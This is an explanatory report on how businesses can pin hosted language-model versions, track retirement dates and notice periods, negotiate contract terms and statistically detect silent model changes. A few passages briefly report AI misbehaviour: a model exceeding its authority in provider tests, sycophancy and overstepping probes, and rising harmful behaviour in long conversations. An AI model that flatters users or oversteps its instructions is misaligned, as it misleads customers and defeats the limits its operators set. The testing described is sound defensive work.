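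On **Amazon Bedrock**, the identifier in the request fixes the version of a Claude model. Some models also need a prefix such as `us.` or `global.`, which lets Amazon handle the request in more than one region. The prefix doesn't change the model, but a bank with rules about where its data goes should check it. The bank should also copy identifiers from the current list rather than guess them, because Anthropic dropped the `-v1` suffix starting with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

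The settings need the same care as the model's name. OpenAI changed the default amount of reasoning to medium with GPT-5.5, and that change alone could make a program that relied on the default behave differently after an upgrade. Google deprecated `temperature`, which controls how random the answers are, in July 2026. A temperature of zero makes answers more consistent while the model stays the same, but it doesn't stop a provider from changing the model.

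### What an outsider can verify

A customer who pins a snapshot relies on the provider's word. In *Silent Updates* (August 2026), Abraham and Bucknall examined how much of it an outsider can check. They answered 29 questions about nine providers, on topics such as version names, release notes and safety evaluations, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. They also used the documentation of seven hosts, including Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud, to answer four more questions. One person scored the answers and recorded a source and quotation for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not rescore the providers.

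The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All of them used versioned or dated identifiers, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. Eight had a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) used it to describe changes in how existing versions behaved.

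None of the nine let an outsider confirm that the system answering requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, but the API offers snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the report doesn't match those model names to the snapshots. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but a customer still can't check that the same weights, system prompt and classifiers are producing the answers.

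That finding is probably the most reliable in the study, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples whenever scores were zero across the board. The totals deserve less weight because nobody repeated the scoring independently, and the points combine things customers badly need, such as a name they can pin, with conveniences such as a machine-readable changelog. The study also measured disclosure, so it doesn't estimate how often providers change a pinned model without announcing it.

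The paper's most striking case involves changes that the provider announced. The Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` while moving it through ten documented releases in 19 months. These weren't silent updates by the paper's definition, because DeepSeek recorded them in its release notes, but a customer who didn't read the notes would have had no warning.

Firmer pins are technically possible. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from its files. Changing any part of the files changes the code, and older versions remain available through the API. A bank could record the hash when it tests a model and compare it later. Replicate couldn't replace the files under the same hash, but the bank would still have to trust it to run the files that the hash identifies. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at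 any other company in the study. They conclude that the obstacle elsewhere isn't technical. That seems right for naming a version, but proving what a remote machine is running is harder.

Contracts can also restrict how customers test a model. The study reads the terms of six of the nine providers as limiting benchmarking (testing a model to measure or compare its performance). Cohere prohibits it explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall argue that this could plausibly extend to benchmarking. These broader clauses are unlikely to affect a bank that tests a model on its own complaints, because it isn't building a competing product. Cohere's explicit ban is more worrying. A bank that wants to share test results with other banks should get written permission from its provider, whichever one it uses.

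### A dated preview that changed

In April 2025, Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, a paid preview with a date in its name. On May 6 it released a newer preview and announced in its release notes that the March name would point to the May model. This switched the model even for customers who had chosen a dated name to avoid such a change.

Many of them protested in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum. One said requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. The new model also seemed to use more of its output limit for reasoning, which cut some answers short. Another participant got an application working again by raising that limit from 8,192 tokens (the small units of text that models process) to about 32,000.

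Google's documentation partly supported its position by warning that previews could change without notice. The protesters accepted this but argued that a date is pointless if the model behind it can change. They were right that the change caused practical harm. The maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had made a mistake in their cost figures for the March model and, according to the thread, could no longer rerun the test to correct it. One developer, like Firerun, would have preferred an outage.

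The evidence was in every response. Google's API returned the name of the May model even when the customer had requested the March one, but one paying customer spent hours looking for a fault in their own code before learning why. Weeks later, another received an email about the end of the May preview and asked what would happen to the March version, which they thought they were still using. A program that compared the requested name with the returned one would have caught the switch on the first request. (For an alias the two names can differ legitimately, so there the program should watch for a change in the returned name.)

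Participants in the thread compared outputs and concluded that Google Cloud was still serving the March model, so customers who could switch hosts could return to it, at least for a while. On June 26, Google redirected both previews on the Gemini API to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, which meant the March name had led to three different versions in less than three months.

A preview, even one with a date in its name, is therefore a poor choice for work that an organization can't easily interrupt. A finished model is safer, but Google's reroutes in late 2026 involved finished models too, so the comparison of names is worth keeping for every model on the Gemini API.

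### Whether to stay on an old version

The best reason to pin a version is that the bank can then investigate its own mistakes. If a customer complains in March about a letter from January, the bank can send the original complaint to the same snapshot several times and see whether the model tends to make that error. With an alias, the model that wrote the letter may no longer be available. Pinning also makes a sudden change easier to explain. A new model version is an unlikely cause, so the bank can focus on its prompts, the provider's infrastructure and the complaints themselves.

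A customer that pins a version can miss improvements, including safety fixes. For example, a customer pinned to GPT-5.6 Sol would have kept a model that exceeded its authority far more often than GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests. An alias wouldn't necessarily have helped, because `gpt-5.6` points to Sol itself and Anthropic's older aliases move only between snapshots of the same minor version. A broad alias such as `gemini-flash-latest` does move across generations, which brings improvements sooner but makes a disruptive change more likely.

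Customers who pin a model version still receive some fixes. In March 2026, OpenAI repaired a small fault in how GPT-5.4 processed images without changing the model's name or asking customers to do anything. The safety argument for following an alias therefore applies mainly to fixes that require training a new model.

A more serious problem with pinning is that differences between the pinned model and newer ones accumulate. Customers who stayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro until December 1, 2026 moved to a newer generation and from a Pro model to a Flash one. According to Releasebot, they also had to change their software because Google had tightened its checks on function calls (which let a model use other programs), replaced the setting that controls how much the model reasons, and removed both the sampling settings and the option to write the start of the model's answer. A bank that made all those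 changes on one day and then found its letters getting worse would struggle to identify the cause.

Updating more often makes each change smaller, but every update needs testing. At the pace of DeepSeek's releases, a bank that followed the alias would have received about six new versions a year without testing any of them first. If it had pinned its version and upgraded twice a year, it would have moved about three releases at a time but could have tested both upgrades. For complaint letters, two tested upgrades seem clearly better. An alias is fine for experiments, or for an internal tool whose users can easily ignore a bad answer.

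Each pin should have a review date well before the provider retires the snapshot. The bank can also test newer versions while it keeps using the pinned one. Its reviewers have time to check 50 extra drafts a day, so a newer model could write those drafts, and none would go to customers.

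## Retirement dates, notice periods and contract terms

The review date for a pinned snapshot depends on how long the provider will keep it running and how much notice the provider gives before retiring it. Most providers publish something about both, usually in documentation they can edit at any time.

### What providers promise

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image models and specialized variants, such as coding models, and a preview may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can give less notice if safety or compliance requires it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but the company has since removed that sentence.

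Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It also lists an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, usually a year after release, but this is a poor guide to when the model will actually be retired. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest date on October 15, 2026 and was still active in early December, with no retirement announced.

| Service | Minimum notice for finished models | Minimum time available |
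|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 6 months, or 3 for variants and image models | None published |
| Claude API | 60 days | Usually a year |
| Gemini API | No number of days | "Earliest" dates for some models |
| Azure | 60 days | 18 months, or 12 for some models |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months, or 45 days for some newer models | 12 months for models launched before September 7, 2026; later ones vary |

Google's promise is the vaguest. Its *Gemini deprecations* listed earliest shutdown months for its Gemini 2.0 models in late 2025, about a year after their release. Google adds, in a note quoted in a forum exchange with mijoharas, that the exact date will follow "with advance notice". That notice has varied a lot. Google gave 63 days' notice for its Imagen 4 image models, according to release notes copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026). It gave 14 days before rerouting `gemini-4-argon`, a change announced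 on December 1 according to Releasebot, and none before rerouting `gemini-3.7-flash`.

Microsoft sets a retirement date when a model launches on Azure, closes the model to new customers after 12 months, and emails existing customers at least 60 days before retirement. It names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date, reasoning that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved. Customers who reserve capacity may not be able to test the replacement in their own region until about 30 days before the old model is retired.

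On Amazon Bedrock, the notice period starts when a model enters the Legacy state. New customers can't start using a Legacy model, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days of inactivity, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. A bank that keeps an old snapshot only for rollback could therefore lose access before it needs the model. Sending the model a few test cases every week should prevent this.

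### How the promises have changed

Anthropic used to promise customers much more time before it retired a model. In autumn 2024, it gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch and promised six months' notice of retirement, except for the little-used Claude 1 family, which got 60 days. Anthropic's own list of dates shows that notice periods shortened in mid-2025. Claude 2 got 181 days' notice in January 2025 and Claude 3 Opus got 189 that June, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 76 in August. Every retirement Anthropic announced in 2026 came with 60 to 62 days' notice.

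OpenAI moved the other way, at least in its published policy. It had no published minimum notice period in November 2025, but had added the six-month minimum by the summer of 2026. Its notices before November 2025 had ranged from three days, for its Codex models in 2023, to a year.

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would leave the API on January 14, 2027. That is 92 days' notice, although OpenAI had already published a six-month minimum, which would have run to April 14. None of the models is a preview, and they don't look like OpenAI's examples of specialized variants. OpenAI's list of retirements includes no safety or compliance reason, and its changelog doesn't include the announcement. The company hadn't dropped its policy, since it gave GPT-5.1 the full six months on October 1. On October 30, a customer started a thread on OpenAI's developer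 forum about a shutdown "without required notice". The thread had no replies by mid-November.

OpenAI may have a good reason for the shorter notice that it hasn't published, but that hardly matters for planning, because a bank that had planned on six months' notice lost three of those months.

OpenAI has also postponed some retirements. It first scheduled `codex-mini-latest` to end on January 16, 2026, then moved the date to February 12. Several audio previews due to end in March lasted until May. A bank can't count on such extensions, but it should recheck the dates it has recorded.

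The announcements contain mistakes. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the same forum that reproduces an OpenAI email from April 2026, opens with a correction that one of the models wasn't retiring. A speech model, which participants hoped to keep, disappeared from OpenAI's list and then came back. In *Clarification needed*, a customer quotes a notice that GPT-5 would end on December 10, but OpenAI's documentation lists December 11.

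Emailed retirement notices are also easy to miss. Anthropic emails customers of its own API but tells cloud customers to check which dates apply to them. A small program that checks the provider's model information every day works better. OpenAI's model list includes a `shutdown_date` field for models that have one, and Azure and Bedrock offer similar fields. The program should raise an alarm when a date appears or changes. Somebody should still read the announcements, because Google has redirected requests from one model to another without the requests failing.

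### How long models last

The table below shows the time between the date in each model's name and the model's retirement from the provider's own API. The date in the name may be a few days before the model's public release.

| Model | Date in name | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 774 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 365 |
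| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 640 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 365 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 491 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 427 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 447 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 504 |

Older models often lasted longer. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 ran for more than three years. But the data can't establish that service lives are shrinking steadily, because the table includes a model from late 2025 only if its provider has already set a retirement date. That leaves out the long-lived models of that generation, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Within the table, Anthropic's recent models have lasted slightly longer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

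It is safer to assume that a finished model from OpenAI or Anthropic currently lasts at least a year, and not to count on much more. Even a year is doubtful for Google's models. Requests for `gemini-4-argon` will have gone to that model for 63 days when the reroute begins.

### Why dates differ between hosts

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, two months after announcing the retirement. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, which listed the model in its main regions until September 10, 143 days later. Amazon moved the model to Legacy on March 10, 19 days after Anthropic's announcement, and gave six months' notice.

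After at least three months in Legacy, an older Bedrock model can enter "public extended access", during which the model's provider may raise the price. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If each of the invented bank's 20,000 monthly complaints takes 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the bank would pay $540 a month at that rate, which is worth paying to avoid a rushed migration.

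Retirement dates can also differ between regions of the same host. In Zurich and São Paulo, Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku as entering Legacy on October 13, 2026 and ending on November 13. That is 31 days, although Amazon promises six months in its policy. Amazon doesn't explain the difference. It may have counted the notice it had given for other regions, but a customer that watched only the Zurich dates would have had a month's notice.

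A cloud host may retire a model before or after the model's provider does. Microsoft's June 2026 schedule listed GPT-5 for retirement on Azure on February 6, 2027, eight weeks after OpenAI's own date. It listed GPT-4.1 for October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's date, though that model stays on Microsoft's government cloud until October 2027.

A model's retirement date can also depend on the type of deployment. Patel (2026), in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, asked whether the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT also affected Azure. It didn't, but the answer gave Azure retirement dates of March 31, 2026 for Standard deployments and October 1 for Provisioned, Global Standard and Data Zone Standard ones. Google's two channels have also listed different information. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer found a date of October 20, 2026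 on Google Cloud and none on the Gemini API.

Official sources sometimes give different retirement dates for the same model on the same service. Anthropic applies its own retirement dates to the Claude models on Microsoft Foundry, so Claude Opus 4.1 would retire there on August 5, 2026, but Microsoft's June schedule listed October 19. A customer in this position should plan for the earlier date and ask which one applies.

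Because retirement dates differ between platforms, a customer may be able to keep a model longer by switching platforms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended on Anthropic's API on November 30, 2026, but Bedrock lists it until April 8, 2027, 129 days later. The invented bank could move to Bedrock and keep its snapshot, though the surrounding system might behave a little differently. This works only if the bank was already using the model on Bedrock, because Bedrock put the model into Legacy on October 8 and closed it to new customers.

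### Why providers retire models

Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. It acknowledges that customers have to migrate, that researchers can no longer repeat studies that used the retired models, and that retirement poses risks to safety and model welfare. OpenAI has cited declining usage and, in its April 2026 email, a wish to improve reliability and make choosing a model simpler. Some customers in the forum thread found that explanation insufficient. One had spent a long time fine-tuning models that were about to be retired, and another planned to switch to open models or another provider.

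The capacity argument is plausible, because a model with few users still occupies expensive machines. But that makes retirement a decision about cost, so a customer willing to pay for the machines has room to negotiate. Amazon kept Claude 3 Haiku running for months after Anthropic stopped, under terms that allowed a higher price.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but customers can't use those models today. A bank that has to explain an old letter can't rerun the complaint through a retired model, so it must collect any evidence it needs from a snapshot before the retirement date.

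### The invented bank's calendar

The invented bank needs 77 days to change models. It spends two weeks testing the new model and three adjusting its prompts. Independent validation, by staff who didn't build the system, takes four weeks. The bank then releases the model in stages over two weeks.

| Notice | Days left after a 77-day change |
|---|---|
| 14 days (OpenAI preview) | 63 too few |
| 60 days (Anthropic's minimum) | 17 too few |
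| 92 days (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) | 15 spare |
| 183 days (GPT-5) | 106 spare |

With 60 days' notice, the bank can't finish switching models in time even if it starts on the day of the announcement. Dropping the staged release would save 14 days, but the bank would still be three days late. At worst, all three would be working days without a model, which is the most the bank's tolerance allows. The bank would then move every complaint at once to a model that had never handled live work, with almost no room for anything else to go wrong.

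Ninety-two days is enough only if nothing fails, because the change takes 105 days if the validators reject the first attempt and need another four weeks. The notice for GPT-4.1 also ran over the end of the year. If the bank had started on October 14, it would have finished on December 30, so a freeze on software changes over the holidays could have used up the 15 spare days.

The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to customers leaving GPT-5. It now recommends GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released on September 29, with 73 days left before GPT-5 ends. A bank that waited for the newer model would have had four days too few to make the switch, despite six months' notice. It would have done better to validate GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer and consider GPT-6.1 Sol later, as an ordinary upgrade.

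Once a Claude model has passed its earliest retirement date, a customer who has received no retirement announcement can count on only 60 more days of access, 17 fewer than the invented bank needs. The bank therefore has to start before a retirement is announced. It makes sense for the bank to count back 77 days from the earliest possible retirement date. For `claude-sonnet-4-6`, that date is February 17, 2027, so the bank would start on December 2, 2026. Anthropic could wait until December 19 to announce a February 17 retirement.

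Starting early may prove unnecessary, as it would have for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the bank would still have a validated successor that it could adopt at any time.

The calendar also limits which models are worth adopting. Suppose the bank adopts a model on its release day and the model lasts 365 days, as Claude Opus 4.1 did. The bank spends the first 77 days getting it into full service and the last 77 preparing its replacement, which leaves 211 days without a migration under way. With `gemini-4-argon`, the bank would finish validation on day 63, the same day Google begins sending requests to a different model.

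### Contract terms worth asking for

A provider can change its published notice period, and the customer may have no remedy if the provider gives less. A bank should therefore ask for a contract that sets the notice period for the model snapshots it uses. The hypothetical bank would want about 120 days, enough for one failed validation and two weeks' margin. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publicly offers longer notice to individual customers, and Microsoft rules out extending its retirement dates.

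Choosing a different host may be easier than negotiating. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a Legacy period of at least six months for that model, compared with 60 days' notice from Anthropic. The earliest retirement date is September 1, 2027 with both. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, GPT-6.1 Sol follows OpenAI's notice terms even on Bedrock, including the exceptions for safety and compliance, and some other newer models get only 45 days. Google Cloud's terms have a clause on discontinued services, but it applies only to listed features and services, so the bank should check whether its model is on the list.

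Notice of changes in behavior is harder to get. Microsoft comes closest, stating in its documentation that the weights and API of a generally available model are fixed and that security patches to the software running it don't affect its outputs. A bank could ask Microsoft to repeat this in the contract. None of the five retirement policies covers a new safety classifier or a change in how the provider's servers do arithmetic. A provider that makes such changes every week will probably refuse to announce each one beforehand. A dated record of past changes is a more modest request, and it would still help the bank explain a sudden rise in compensation offers.

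Some customers can keep using a model after it is retired. OpenAI may provide dedicated capacity "in some cases" and refers customers to its sales team. AWS allows customers to make a "private arrangement" with the model's provider. Neither company publishes a price or says who qualifies, so the bank should ask for a quotation when it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. It should also ask early about reserved capacity on Bedrock, since AWS won't create new reservations for a model that has entered Legacy status.

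EU rules require that the bank be able to end the contract on certain grounds. It would help if the contract listed retirement of the model at short notice and material changes in its behavior among those grounds, and entitled the bank to recover any unused prepayment in either case. The five retirement policies contain no such right, so the bank would need to negotiate one.

Providers readily help customers move to another model on the same service. OpenAI and Anthropic publish migration guides, and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can update a customer's software for the recommended replacement. Microsoft can move a reserved deployment to a new model in 20 to 30 minutes without downtime. A bank that wants help moving to a competitor has to ask for it separately, starting with the right to keep using the old snapshot while it tests the new provider's model.

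## Detecting that a model's behavior has changed

A customer who suspects that a hosted model has changed needs to find out whether the provider is now serving a different system and whether the difference harms the customer's own work. A model change may not affect a particular task, and problems with a task can have other causes.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers mistook these changes in GPT-4's behavior for a loss of capability.

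*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical response, argued that GPT-4's behavior had changed but its ability had not. The June model was worse at following an instruction to return only code. It put formatting marks around the code, which stopped the code from running, and the test counted this as failure. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the share of working programs was 52% in March and 70% in June, so the model had become better at programming.

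The argument about prime numbers is harder to settle. The paper originally tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that neither could do the task. The figures above come from a later test with equal numbers of primes and composites, which still shows a large gap between the versions. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. The critics left out numbers with a factor below 30, but Chen and colleagues drew from all composites, about half of which are even. A model that checks only a few small divisors would do well on Chen and colleagues' numbers and badly on the critics'.

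Whoever was right, software that ran GPT-4's code unedited would have broken in June, and the critics accept that such drift makes it hard to build reliable products. But the study compared two named snapshots, so it measures how much an upgrade can change a model's behavior, not how often providers update models silently.

### Methods that detect any change

Some providers include information about the underlying system in their responses, but it isn't a dependable sign that the model has changed. OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` field is supposed to identify the configuration that handled a request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these values for six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026, keeping the prompt and settings constant. Even the steadiest name, the pinned snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-05-13`, returned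 37 different values, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The field also reflects the servers, so these differences don't show that OpenAI changed the model's weights, and an alarm triggered by every new value would be useless. OpenAI has deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API leaves it out.

A customer therefore has to compare the model's answers from two periods and work out whether chance could explain the difference.

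Log-probability tracking is the cheapest way to detect a change in a model's behavior. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could choose, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send only the letter "x", request one token in reply and record these values. They repeat the request many times because the values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed. To compare two periods, they average each token's log probability within each period, then calculate the mean difference across tokens.

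To judge whether that difference is unusually large, they pool the responses, split them at random into two groups and calculate the difference again. They do this many times. If very few random splits produce a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. (Statisticians call this a permutation test.)

Log-probability tracking can detect a change from a single token because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, which shifts token probabilities everywhere. Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models and could detect changes as small as one step of further training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for model equality testing, which compares whole passages of text. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly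 requests would cost $0.14 for log-probability tracking, $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for model equality testing.

The main drawback is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint here is one model as served by one company.) The method can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a provider shortening its answers at busy times.

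Model equality testing works with any API that returns text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, start with a reference sample, which can come from an open model's published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. In their main experiments they used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each, and measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The distance between the old and new samples is:

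distance = similarity within the old sample + similarity within the new sample − 2 × similarity between old and new

If the model's behavior hasn't changed, an old answer resembles a new one about as closely as it resembles another old one, so the distance is near zero. Suppose two old answers match at 30% of positions on average, as do two new ones, but an old and a new answer match at only 22%. The distance is then 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.22 = 0.16, and a permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least that large.

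With these samples, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a provider had reduced the precision of a model's weights or added a watermark to its text. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. Each audit cost less than $1. A customer can test with prompts from its own work, which makes the result more relevant but doesn't show whether the model's behavior has changed on other prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on companies that resell access to models, warns against treating a pass as proof that the right model is running.

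Border-input tracking needs only the first token of each answer. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most probable token, so most prompts produce the same first token every time. A border input is a prompt for which two first tokens are almost equally probable, so tiny variations in the provider's arithmetic determine which one appears. A small change to the model usually makes one of them more probable, and the other stops appearing.

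In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) find border inputs by sending very short prompts three times each and keeping any that produce more than one first token. They sample up to five of these prompts 50 times each for a baseline, then three times each at every check. Several prompts are necessary because three answers to an evenly tied prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, while the chance of this happening to all five at once is about one in a thousand.

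This method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Border inputs were found on 78% of 131 live endpoints. It fails when a model reasons before answering and the API hides the reasoning, as happened with two OpenAI open-weight models on Amazon Bedrock. It also depends on a low temperature, a setting that Google has deprecated.

A behavioral fingerprint records how a model responds to a fixed set of prompts, which the customer can reuse after the model changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes 800 short requests for each fingerprint and converts the answers into lists of numbers that a program can compare. The system takes a new fingerprint every few hours and reports a change only when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold.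 In controlled trials, it detected a change of model, version, serving software or numerical precision with the first fingerprint after the change, but took 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper fingerprint on recent models. They asked each model five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a number from a list, 50 times each. Models have characteristic preferences, so the counts of their answers help to identify them. One audit costs an estimated $0.035 for GPT-6 Sol and $0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, after a single larger sample that costs less than a dollar. A daily check of GPT-6 Sol would cost about $13 a year.

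Miao and colleagues designed this test to catch resellers that substitute one model for another. A new system prompt or a different output limit can cause a mismatch even when the model is the same, which they count as a weakness. That sensitivity is useful to a customer who wants to know about any change, as long as the customer keeps its own settings constant.

| Method | What the customer needs | Reported cost | What it can miss |
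|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | An API that returns log probabilities | $0.14 a year, hourly | Changes that appear only after the first token |
| Model equality testing | A reference sample of text | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year, hourly | Small changes, and prompts outside the sample |
| Border-input tracking | Low temperature and a visible first token | $2.20 a year, hourly | Changes that don't affect the tied prompts |
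| Fingerprint of 800 requests | Text answers | Not stated | Slight changes of settings, at first |
| Fingerprint of 250 requests | Text answers and a stored reference | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Changes that don't affect the five questions |

A provider that recognized the test prompts could keep its answers to them the same while changing everything else. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly. A bank has little reason to suspect its provider of this, but it should check that its contract allows such testing, since some contracts restrict benchmarking.

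### What the methods found on live services

In the largest field study, Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, although customers might expect a model with published weights to be especially stable.

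That share partly reflects which endpoints they watched, since most belonged to companies that mainly serve open-weight models. But providers still differed widely after adjusting for observation time. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in total, or about one per endpoint every four years. The other seven providers had about one per endpoint every year. OpenAI's own 19 endpoints had none.

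Nobody confirmed these suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts, declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The study may also have missed smaller changes, because it compared each 24 hours with the next and flagged a difference only if it exceeded the recent average difference by 12 standard deviations. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers, which limits what their customers can conclude.

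Border-input tracking has detected a better-confirmed change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used it to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days in early 2026 and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a model host. The company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

The same open-weight model can also behave consistently at one host and erratically at another. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues detected no changes in Kimi K2 at Moonshot, its developer, but almost every fingerprint from the host DeepInfra triggered an alarm. In December, they detected a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Gao and colleagues earlier found that 11 of 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024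 differed from the published weights.

None of these results shows that the models became worse at anything. Parasail's new hardware may have made no difference to any customer's work.

### Monitoring the work itself

The invented bank has to measure its sorting and its letters to know whether they have become worse. A good place to start is a fixed set of old complaints for which staff have agreed on the correct category. Every week, a program sends the set to the model and scores its answers against the agreed categories. Because the complaints in the set stay the same, a change in the customers who complain can't affect the score.

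The bank can also run a program on all 1,000 live drafts a day to count refusals, missing reference numbers and characters that don't belong in an English letter, and to record the length of each draft. Tracking length would have revealed the change in GPT-4 immediately, because its average answer to Chen and colleagues' prime-number questions shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. GPT-4 also refused far more often, answering 97.6% of questions from an opinion survey in March and 22.1% in June.

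Staff corrections are the bank's best source of evidence, because seven people already read every draft. Each reviewer should record what they changed and choose the reason from a short list. The software can record how long each draft took, so the bank can compare the average with its 3.15-minute limit.

Pooling these records matters more than making any one reviewer more careful. Suppose the bank's drafts normally offer compensation in 100 of 1,000 cases a day, and an update adds the 30 unwarranted offers described earlier. The daily total usually varies by about nine either way, so a rise of 30 is noticeable on the first day. A single reviewer would see about 14 offers rise to 18 or 19, which is hard to distinguish from the usual variation of almost four.

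Some behavior appears too rarely in ordinary work to measure this way, so the bank needs probes, which are test cases written to provoke it. To test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, staff can write the same complaint twice, once calmly and once angrily with a threat to go to the newspapers. The model should make the same offer both times because the facts are identical. To test whether the model oversteps its instructions, staff can write complaints it has no authority to resolve, such as a demand for a refund above its limit. The model's draft should refer the customer to a manager.

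Some of the probes should be long exchanges. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed, which a set of single letters might not have revealed. The name was an alias, so the two tests may have reached different models.

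A clean result on a small set of probes is weak evidence. If the model oversteps in none of 100 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 1,000 complaints a day, a fault that affected 3% of drafts would spoil 30 a day.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the bank's model sorts 95% of complaints correctly and an update reduces this to 92%, adding 30 wrongly sorted complaints a day. The reviewers have 150 spare minutes a day between them, so the backlog grows if each error takes more than five minutes to correct.

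A test for this fall can fail in two ways. It can raise an alarm when nothing has changed, and the bank might accept a 5% chance of that (the significance level). It can also miss a real fall. If the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting one (the power), the number of cases it needs in each run is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,060

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the chosen significance and power. The middle bracket measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The last term is the square of the fall that the bank wants to detect, so halving that fall roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

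If labelling a case takes three minutes, the same as checking a draft, the bank can label 50 a day in its reviewers' spare time.

| Fall in accuracy | Labelled cases per run | Working days to label them |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 140 | 3 |
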